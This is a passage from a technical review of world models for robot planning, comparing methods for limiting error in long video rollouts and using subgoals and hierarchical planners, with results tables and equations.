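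$$r\,\lVert \hat x^{+} - x_0 \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert \hat x^{-} - x_0 \rVert^2$$

with

$$\hat x^{+} = (1-\beta)\,\hat x_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\hat x_{\text{new}}, \qquad \hat x^{-} = (1+\beta)\,\hat x_{\text{old}} - \beta\,\hat x_{\text{new}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the generated continuation, $\hat x_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model, $\hat x_{\text{new}}$ is the prediction of the model being trained, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that for some pixel the old prediction is 0, the continuation's value is 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss is then lowest when the new prediction is $2r - 1$. Training therefore moves the prediction toward 1 for the best continuations ($r = 1$) and toward −1 for the worst ($r = 0$), and leaves it at 0 for average ones ($r = 0.5$).

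Bardhan and colleagues tested rollouts of 14 consecutive clips (70 frames, or about 11 seconds) on DROID recordings. Compared with the old model, the new one lowered LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.070 and raised PSNR from 23.0 to 24.4 decibels for the fixed cameras, and it lowered LPIPS from 0.310 to 0.277 for the wrist camera. It beat the old model on about 98% of the recordings, and people who saw both models' videos beside the real one preferred the new model's 80% of the time. The improvement also held when the researchers scored only the pixels of the handled objects. Error still grew over the rollout, but more slowly.

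Most of this gain may come from training on generated histories rather than from the rewards. Bardhan and colleagues also trained the model on its own histories with recorded frames as targets and no rewards, much as the 2015 methods did. Over ten clips, the version with rewards was ahead by only about 0.2 decibels on both kinds of camera.

The reward has the same weakness as the earlier targets. If a cup is in the wrong place in the generated history, a continuation that slides it back to its recorded position scores higher than one that moves it correctly from where it stands. The model learns by comparing its own continuations with each other rather than directly from the recording, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

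### Choosing which past frames to use

Some errors come from missing information, such as when the arm hides an object. A camera on the robot's wrist is especially prone to this because it moves with the gripper, which often blocks its view.

*Mem-World* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a search through earlier views to Ctrl-World. The system represents the scene as many small surface patches and records when each one was in the wrist camera's view. The next actions determine where that camera will be, so the system can find earlier frames that show the surfaces about to appear. It gives more weight to patches that face the camera and are close to it, about 31% more weight to patches on the handled object, and less weight to old views. The highest-scoring frames then become inputs for the next prediction.

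Zheng and colleagues chose 34 DROID recordings in which the gripper hid an object for a while or the wrist camera moved back and forth. They predicted 20 seconds of each. To isolate the effect of memory, they used one base model with three ways of choosing past frames:

| Past frames | PSNR, fixed cameras | PSNR, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 21.3 dB | 15.0 dB |
| Evenly spaced | 22.6 dB | 17.1 dB |
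| Chosen by visible surfaces | 24.8 dB | 19.0 dB |

On the wrist camera, the difference between the first and last rows corresponds to about 60% less squared error. That is larger than the gain from rewards in the study by Bardhan and colleagues, but these recordings were chosen because memory matters in them. Most of the retrieved frames are themselves predictions, so if the model once draws a cup with the wrong shape, the memory can preserve that mistake just as it would a correct view.

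Removing old frames from a model's input can make long rollouts more accurate. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, took models that normally keep every generated frame as input and, without retraining them, removed all but the real opening scene and the six most recent steps. With one such model, LPIPS fell from 0.390 to 0.143 on BridgeV2, a set of real robot recordings, and by 18% to 20% on three other datasets. The old generated frames seem to have drawn attention away from the recent ones, though Wu and colleagues could not rule out that the models handle very long inputs badly. Like Mem-World, their method keeps a few informative views and leaves out the rest.

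### Generating the video in one pass

A faster model does not automatically drift less, but it lets a planner compare more actions in the same time. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftWorld*, replaced the many denoising steps of a diffusion model with a single pass through the network. A plain one-pass network trained on squared error would return to averaging the possible futures. DriftWorld generates several futures for the same actions during training and moves each one, $x$, by

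$$V(x) = c\,(y^{+} - \hat y^{-})$$

where $y^{+}$ is the recorded future, $\hat y^{-}$ is a weighted average of the other generated futures, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on how similar they are to $x$. Once the other futures are centred on the recorded one, $V$ is zero and the samples may stay different from each other. Squared error would go on pulling every sample to the same point. Lu and colleagues also count the current frame among the futures to move away from, because a model can otherwise get a low error by predicting that an action changes very little.

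On the simulated block-pushing task Push-T, DriftWorld had a lower squared error over 64 frames than the video model from generative predictive control, the 2025 system of Qi and colleagues (0.0020 against 0.0033). Over full episodes of about 250 frames, DriftWorld's error tripled to 0.0061, while the older model's stayed at 0.0033. DriftWorld still had a slightly better average PSNR over these episodes. PSNR is logarithmic, so a few very bad rollouts affect it less than they affect the average squared error. So DriftWorld probably stays accurate in most episodes and goes badly wrong in some.

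On real robot recordings, Lu and colleagues added a second training stage in which, as in Self Forcing, the model received its own predictions as input. This stage lowered LPIPS from 0.109 to 0.097, but the rollouts were only eight frames long.

### Ranking policies is easier than choosing actions

Researchers often use long rollouts to test policies without a robot. The policy receives a predicted image, chooses an action, and receives the next predicted image. All five groups in the table compared the results with the policies' performance in the real world or in a conventional simulator.

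| Study | Policies | Correlation with true performance | Planning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardhan and colleagues | Three, on three tasks | 0.82 (Ctrl-World: 0.80) | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Several training stages, on four tasks | 0.85 to 0.99 | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two, on five tasks | 0.97 (Ctrl-World: 0.85) | None |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight, on many tasks | 0.99 | None |
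| Lu and colleagues | Seven or nine, on three simulated tasks | 0.96 to 1.00 | Choice among 50 suggestions |

These correlations are high partly because an error that affects all policies alike does not change their order. If three policies really succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and a world model wrongly shows a quarter of each policy's successes as failures, the success rates in the model are 30%, 45% and 60%, and the correlation is still perfect. Zheng and colleagues saw this pattern. Success rates were generally lower in their model than on the real robot, by a similar amount on every task. Wang and colleagues saw slightly higher rates in the model on three of their four tasks.

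Averaging over many rollouts also helps. Suppose two policies differ by 1 pixel in how close they bring a cup to its goal, and each rollout has an independent random error of 3 pixels. The better policy ranks higher only 59% of the time with one rollout each, but almost always with 500 each. Jeon and colleagues ran 4,186 rollouts for eight policies, or about 520 per policy. A policy can also react to a misplaced object in the predicted image, whereas a candidate plan is a fixed list of actions.

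The scoring method can also compensate for the model's failures. In the rollouts of Jeon and colleagues, the scene was usually stable until the robot touched something, and then the object might dissolve or change shape. A vision-language model scored each rollout from 0 to 5 and was instructed to give 3 points to a policy that reached the right object before the prediction failed. When rollouts were scored only as success or failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922, which is still high. So a model can rank policies well even when it often fails to predict what happens after contact, but a planner needs that prediction to choose between two grasps.

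Planning removes most of these advantages. The candidates all start from one scene, each gets only one or a few rollouts, and many differ only slightly. The search also favours candidates that the model overestimates. For the planner in *World Action Planner* (2026), the resulting loss is at most twice the model's error in predicted value, plus any error in the ranking. The first term is the same limit as in *HaM-World*.

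*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tests a model for such small differences directly. It takes 10,000 recorded steps and changes each action slightly, in the direction that brings the model's prediction closer to the recorded outcome. If the prediction for the altered action is closer to that outcome than the prediction for the true action, the model ranks a wrong action above the true one. The test then runs the altered action in a simulator to find its actual outcome.

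Lu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two uses. For planning, they used the ranking method of Qi and colleagues with several video models, and let each model rank 50 suggestions at a time from two diffusion policies:

| Video model | First policy, overlap score | Second policy, overlap score | Time for 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.612 | – |
| One pass, squared error | 0.639 | 0.609 | 0.9 s |
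| Generative predictive control | 0.698 | 0.614 | 2.2 s |
| AVDC, a diffusion model | 0.726 | 0.682 | 106 s |
| DriftWorld | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.9 s |

The model from generative predictive control ranked seven policies on this task well, with a correlation of 0.86, but using it to choose actions improved the second policy's score by only 0.002. The two one-pass models share a network design and differ in their training loss, and only DriftWorld improved the choice of actions. Better training can therefore improve planning as well as images.

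But DriftWorld's planning test used short sequences, so it does not show that a model with stable long rollouts lets a robot plan further ahead. The training data also matters. With 50 suggestions, IRASim's score on this task more than doubled when the video model and its scoring network were trained on the policy's own attempts as well as demonstrations.

Stable rollouts could make some errors harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues report that their model may predict a successful grasp of a ball when the fingers do not press on opposite sides of it. A real ball would slip out, but the predicted one keeps its shape, rises with the gripper and stays in view for the rest of the video. If the ball blurred or dissolved, a confidence estimate might detect the error. Without such signs, a planner comparing this video with one of a sound grasp would have no basis for ranking the sound grasp higher.

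## Do subgoals and longer prediction steps extend the reach of planning?

Subgoals can extend a planner's reach a great deal, mostly by giving it nearer targets rather than more accurate predictions. A short rollout is enough to reach each subgoal, and the robot takes a new picture before it plans the next part. Longer prediction steps slow the growth of error because the model covers the same stretch of time in fewer predictions, but on their own they have improved planning much less. Both methods reduce how often a model has to predict from its own output.

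Suppose a task takes 60 steps and the robot splits it into six problems of 10 steps. With a one-step error of 0.5 pixels and $L$ = 1.1, the error bound is more than 1,500 pixels after 60 steps but only 8 pixels after 10. Splitting the task also shrinks the search. With only two possible actions at each step, the whole task has about $10^{18}$ action sequences and each part has 1,024.

Ordinary visual model predictive control (MPC) already uses short rollouts and takes a new camera image between them. Subgoals add an intermediate target that a short rollout can reach. Without subgoals, planning often failed even with a perfect simulator when the rollouts ended long before the final goal.

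The split helps only if every subgoal lies on a route to the final goal and the planner can reliably get from each one to the next in ten steps. If it reaches each target 90% of the time and a single miss ruins the attempt, it completes all six parts only 53% of the time. Choosing the subgoals is also a kind of long-range prediction, because the robot needs to know what the scene could look like 10, 20 or 50 steps from now.

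### Generating subgoal images

Nair and Finn (2019) added subgoals to visual MPC in *Hierarchical Foresight*. Their method, hierarchical visual foresight, generates images of intermediate scenes and uses as subgoals the ones that make the task easiest to plan.

The subgoal images come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a few random numbers into a realistic image. Nair and Finn trained it on images from random movements, with eight numbers per image. When the objects change between episodes, the network also receives the first camera image so that it draws the objects in the scene. A set of $K$ subgoals therefore takes $8K$ numbers to specify, compared with 12,288 for a single 64-by-64 colour image.

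The method chooses the subgoals $s_1, \dots, s_K$ between the start $s_0$ and the goal $s_g$ by solving

$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_K}\ \max\{C(s_0,s_1),\ C(s_1,s_2),\ \dots,\ C(s_K,s_g)\}$$

$C(s_i,s_j)$ is the predicted cost of the best plan from image $s_i$ to image $s_j$, measured as the squared pixel difference between the last predicted frame and $s_j$. Minimising the largest cost favours an even split. Segments with costs of 1 and 9 have the same total as two segments with costs of 5, but the first pair includes a harder segment. In practice, minimising the average cost worked almost as well.

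Nair and Finn's method runs one search inside another. The outer CEM draws 200 sets of subgoals and refits to the best 40. To score each set, an inner CEM plans every segment with a video prediction model, SV2P, using 200 candidate action sequences per round for about five rounds. Two subgoals create three segments, so one round of the outer search takes roughly 600,000 rollouts, compared with 160 in total for Finn and Levine's first search in 2016. Nair and Finn therefore choose the subgoals once, at the start. The robot then uses visual MPC to approach each subgoal in turn, moving on when the camera image is close enough or it reaches a step limit.

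They tested the method first in a simulated maze, where a block has to pass through narrow gaps in two walls. The table gives success rates on the hardest version, over 100 trials each:

| Planning horizon | No subgoals | One subgoal | Two subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| 10 steps | 46% | 55% | 37% |
| 15 steps | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Differences of less than about 14 points could be chance, but two subgoals clearly helped at 5 steps, mainly by giving the planner a target it could reach. Less accumulated error within a rollout can't explain the improvement, because both planners made 5-step rollouts. A larger search for actions doesn't explain it either, because without subgoals, five times as many candidates raised the success rate only from 33% to 35%.

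Using more than two subgoals lowered success, and with five or more the method failed. Nair and Finn attribute this to the outer search, which had to choose more subgoals with the same number of samples. When they placed the subgoals by hand at the gaps, success was generally highest but not perfect, so the short-range predictions and the pixel score probably caused the remaining failures.

In the other simulated tests, a robot arm at a desk had to close a sliding door, push two blocks off the desk, close the door and push off one block, or close the door and push off two. The baselines were visual MPC without subgoals, a policy trained to reach generated images (RIG), and visual MPC with subgoals from a network that predicts a likely frame between start and goal (TAP). With two subgoals, hierarchical visual foresight beat all of them by at least 20 percentage points on every task.

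Nair and Finn report that, on three of the four tasks, their subgoal method succeeded almost three times as often as RIG or planning without subgoals. On the longest task, for example, success rose from about 15% to 42%. Using only one subgoal gave no benefit on that task. TAP's subgoals were too close to the start or the goal to help.

The generated subgoal images often showed the gripper at the door handle or next to a block. Pixel difference mostly rewards matching the arm's position. This is a known weakness, but it may be an advantage with these subgoals, because reaching them requires moving the arm to the position shown.

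To test the method on real scenes, Nair and Finn trained the networks on about 15,000 recordings of a real arm among cluttered objects, then generated subgoals between the first and last images of other recordings. Some subgoals showed the arm reaching for or grasping the object that had to move. No robot tried to follow the subgoals, so the test shows only that the method can generate sensible intermediate scenes.

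### Predicting seconds at a time

The second approach trains a model to predict further ahead in each step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, which uses two latent world models. The lower one predicts a fraction of a second ahead from an ordinary action. The upper one predicts up to 4 seconds ahead from a macro-action, a short code that another network computes from all the actions over that interval. For the real robot arm, this code has four numbers.

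Both models predict the same kind of features, so the upper model's output can serve directly as a target for the lower planner. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The lower planner then searches for ordinary actions that lead to the first predicted subgoal. Both searches restart after each new camera image.

The HWM team compared the two models' predictions with held-out robot recordings. To predict 2 seconds ahead, the lower model needs up to 16 predictions in a row, while the upper model needs one. The lower model was more accurate up to about 1 second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. A single long prediction starts with a larger error, presumably in part because four numbers can't describe every detail of the movement, but it doesn't build on errors from earlier predictions.

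A real Franka arm received one image of the finished task and no intermediate images. The flat planner used only the lower model.

| Planner | Move a cup | Move a box | Open or close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The effect is large, based on 50 trials per object and 35 with drawers. The flat planner succeeded only on drawer tasks that needed a straight push or pull. To pick up a cup, the gripper first has to move away from its position in the goal image, which worsens the flat planner's score.

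HWM's advantage also grew with distance to the goal in simulation. On Push-T, the flat planner succeeded 84%, 55% and 17% of the time for goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away, while HWM succeeded 89%, 78% and 61% of the time. Enlarging the flat model to about the combined size of the two HWM models did not help.

### Predicting directly from the first state

A model can also skip the intermediate predictions altogether. In their 2019 paper on multi-step models, Asadi and colleagues trained a separate function for each number of steps:

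$$\hat x_{t+h} = \hat T_h(x_t,\, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1})$$

Every prediction starts from the true first state, so no function ever receives a predicted state as input. For a world without randomness, they bound the error in the predicted total reward. If $\delta$ is the average one-step error and $\varepsilon_h$ the average error of $\hat T_h$, the bounds are proportional to

$$\delta\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h) \quad\text{for a rollout, and}\quad \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\varepsilon_h \quad\text{for direct prediction}$$

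At $H$ = 10, the first sum is 45$\delta$ and the second has nine terms, so direct prediction has the lower bound if its errors average less than five times the one-step error.

That condition may not hold, because longer action sequences are harder to learn. Direct prediction also doesn't change how sensitive physical outcomes are to small differences, such as the 2 mm that can decide whether a gripper catches a cup's rim. On three standard control tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, controllers trained with the multi-step model performed at least as well as those trained with the one-step model.

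Gao and Xu (2026) applied the idea to planning from images in *Fast LeWorldModel*. Their model, Fast-LeWM, uses one network for predictions of all lengths. It takes the planned actions in order and predicts the features after the first action, after the first two, and so on, each time from the current image. It produces all five predictions for a plan at once, which roughly halved the time for the whole CEM search.

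Gao and Xu also tested predictions over 50 simulator steps, which took LeWorldModel ten consecutive predictions and Fast-LeWM two. Fast-LeWM's error was lower throughout and grew more slowly on all four tasks. With the same search settings, horizon and scoring rule, Fast-LeWM had an average success rate of 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel. In a repeat with seven random seeds, the rates were 85.7% and 81.2%. This comparison isolates the benefit of better prediction more than most experiments do, but not fully, because the two models also learned different features and so measure distance to the goal differently.

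Lengthening the prediction step alone can reduce planning success. When Gao and Xu made LeWorldModel predict the result of 25 simulator actions in a single step, its success rate fell to 71.0%. Fast-LeWM did better because it also learned to predict the intermediate states. Without that extra training, its success rate was 84.5%, slightly below the original model's.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026) add a memory of past actions to this kind of direct prediction in *PACE-WM*, because one image of an arm doesn't show which way the arm is moving. They built a test in which similar images hid opposite directions of motion and gave each planner 25 actions. Fast-LeWM succeeded 64% of the time, and PACE-WM 97%. Fast-LeWM reached 90% when it had 50 actions and made a second plan from a new image. Its first plans had failed mostly because they lacked information about the motion, an error that is present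 before any rollout begins.

PACE-WM also predicts each plan's outcome twice, once directly and once through an intermediate state, and scores the plan by the smaller of its two improvements over a reference plan. If one plan gains 5 by the direct prediction and 1 by the split one, while another gains 3 by both, the planner picks the second. This scoring gives some protection against plans that look good only because one of the predictions is wrong. It raised average success on four tasks from 95.8% to 98.0%.

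Fast-LeWM and PACE-WM both planned only 25 simulator steps at a time. Gao and Xu note that longer plans would still be hard for CEM to search, and suggest combining direct prediction with subgoals.

### Subgoals the planner cannot reach

Adding an upper level can also make planning worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added an HWM-style upper level to LeWorldModel and left the lower model unchanged. The table gives success rates on Push-T by the distance to the goal in simulator steps:

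| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Hierarchy, free search | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| Hierarchy, search near recorded actions | 89% | 49% | 33% |
| Same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 71% | 64% | 22% |

The naive hierarchy in the second row did worse than the flat planner at every distance. The lower planner was not the main problem, since it succeeded 73% of the time at 50 steps when Caselli and colleagues gave it real future states from the recordings as subgoals.

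The upper search went wrong because its score covers only the end of the plan. The search looks for macro-actions whose last predicted state matches the goal, but the score leaves out the first predicted state, which is the one the robot will try to reach. Caselli and colleagues measured the effect in a plan with two upper steps. With the macro-actions from a real recording, the squared error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, it was 0.347 at the first and 0.011 at the second. This was another case of model exploitation, now at the upper level, in which the search chose macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a state that was useless as a target.

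Caselli and colleagues encoded action sequences from the training recordings and let the search try only small variations on them, much as earlier planners limited ordinary actions. This raised success at both longer distances. At 50 steps, choosing the subgoals once and following them in order raised success further. At 75 steps, it worked worse than choosing again along the way, probably because an early mistake in a long list of subgoals then stays uncorrected.

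The gains over the flat planner, 11 points at 50 steps and 15 at 75, are somewhat inflated because each planner's score is the best of several settings, and the hierarchy had eight settings at each distance while the flat planner had two or three. HWM did considerably better on the same task with a larger model. HWM also restricts its macro-actions to the range that covers the middle 96% of training values in each dimension.

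### Predicting where the planner will end up

A subgoal can be realistic but unreachable from the robot's current state. Suppose the task is to open a drawer that a cup is blocking. An upper world model may predict an open drawer, which is a realistic scene, but the lower planner will pull the drawer against the cup and fail to open it.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RS-JEPA, in which the upper level instead learns to predict where the lower planner actually ends up when given a subgoal. The paper calls this a self-model. For the blocked drawer, a good self-model predicts that the drawer will still be shut, so a plan that first moves the cup aside scores better.

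Write $g_m$ for the $m$-th subgoal in a plan of $M$ and $\hat z_m$ for the predicted features where the planner ends up. Then

$$\hat z_m = g_m + \Delta(\hat z_{m-1},\, g_m)$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted shortfall. If $\Delta$ is always zero, the plan appears to end exactly at its last subgoal, whatever comes before. The best-looking choice is then to aim straight for the final goal, and the hierarchy behaves like a flat planner. Earlier subgoals can improve the score only if the model has learned that some targets are hard to reach from some places.

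Demonstrations can't teach this because they always reach their targets. RS-JEPA therefore practises reaching subgoals, records where it ends up and retrains the self-model on the results. It also stores each place it ends up as an example of a target it did reach. On each set of simulated tasks, it practised for five rounds of about 2,000 episodes.

LIBERO-Long is a set of long tasks for a simulated robot arm given written instructions. In the comparison by He and colleagues, every method received the same amount of training. The strongest competing method, Metro-WM, takes its subgoals from stored images of real scenes.

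| Planner | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|
| Flat (V-JEPA 2-AC) | 11.6% |
| HWM | 20.3% |
| Metro-WM | 37.2% |
| RS-JEPA before practice | 11.5% |
| RS-JEPA with an upper world model instead of a self-model | 27.4% |
| RS-JEPA trained on imagined landings | 31.3% |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7% |
| Subgoals from demonstrations | 61.2% |

The drop from 50.7% to 27.4% is the most informative comparison because the two versions differed only in what the upper level predicted. Both had the same lower planner, kind of search and amount of practice. Training on imagined landings did worse because the lower world model overestimated how often the lower planner would arrive, and the self-model learned the same error.

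He and colleagues also measured the distance at which each planner still succeeded half the time. That distance was 32 steps for the flat planner and 179 for RS-JEPA, which needed about 18 times fewer model evaluations per decision.

They prove that the reach can grow exponentially with the number of levels. If the lowest planner can look $H$ steps ahead and each of $K$ upper levels uses up to $M$ subgoals, the system reaches every goal within

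$$H M^K$$

steps, at a cost that grows only in proportion to $K$. With $H$ = 10, $M$ = 3 and two upper levels, that is 90 steps. The proof assumes that the world has no randomness, that the world model is perfect, that the self-model is accurate and that each search finds the best plan. In the experiment, each level multiplied the reach by about 1.9 instead of 3. And since the proof assumes perfect predictions from the start, the reach it promises comes from nearer targets and not from smaller prediction errors.

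On a real arm, the system practised for 360 episodes and then attempted six tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 64 of 120 trials, compared with 26 before practice, 24 for the flat planner and 43 for Metro-WM. With a cup in front of the drawer, it succeeded 12 times and the flat planner 3 times.

A self-model requires practice, about 10,000 episodes for each set of simulated tasks. It also describes one particular planner, so it becomes outdated when the planner or the robot changes. He and colleagues tested such a change by halving the largest movement the arm could make. After two more rounds of practice, RS-JEPA inserted a peg in 11 of 20 trials, while Metro-WM succeeded in 3 after the same amount of practice.

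### Less error or an easier problem?

A hierarchy reduces the number of predictions in each rollout, the size of each search and the distance to each target, all at once. Some experiments change only one or two of these.

In the HWM experiments on the real arm, the flat planner's success rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box when it was given one extra image, prepared by hand, of the gripper at the grasp point. The world model had not changed, so its predictions had already been good enough for each half of the task. The planner had failed because distance to the final image was a bad guide for the first half. HWM also reached 80% with the same images, so its upper level was useful only for finding the subgoal.

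In another experiment, set in a simulated maze, they replaced the upper level's macro-actions with plain lists of all the actions in each long step. Success fell from 95% to 52% on medium routes and from 83% to 37% on long ones. Both versions made equally long steps, so the number of predictions doesn't explain the difference. The macro-actions were shorter than the lists, which left the search fewer numbers to choose, but they may also have made prediction easier for the model.

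*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested the goal score separately. Each level of the model has its own features, and higher levels predict further ahead. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher-level features kept the robot's position but lost the exact pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. These features therefore measure progress through the maze better than the lower-level ones.

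Zhang and colleagues compared planning at every level with a flat planner that used these features to score plans but made all its predictions with the lowest-level model. A separately trained flat model succeeded 18% of the time.

| Levels in the model | Flat planning with the best higher-level score | Planning at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

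With two levels, the better score accounts for more than half of the gain over the separate flat model. With three levels, it accounts for very little, so most of the gain came from dividing the task into parts. That division shortens the rollouts, shrinks the search and brings the targets closer, and this experiment can't separate these three effects. Running both planners with a perfect simulator would show how much of the gain remains without prediction error.

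Some evidence suggests that the nearer targets subgoals provide matter. In expert recordings from four simulated environments, the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, and its correlation with progress was only 0.48 to 0.75. The distance to the next subgoal fell much more steadily, with a correlation of 0.89 to 1.00. A planner that follows subgoals therefore gets a more consistent signal at each step, even if its predictions are no better.
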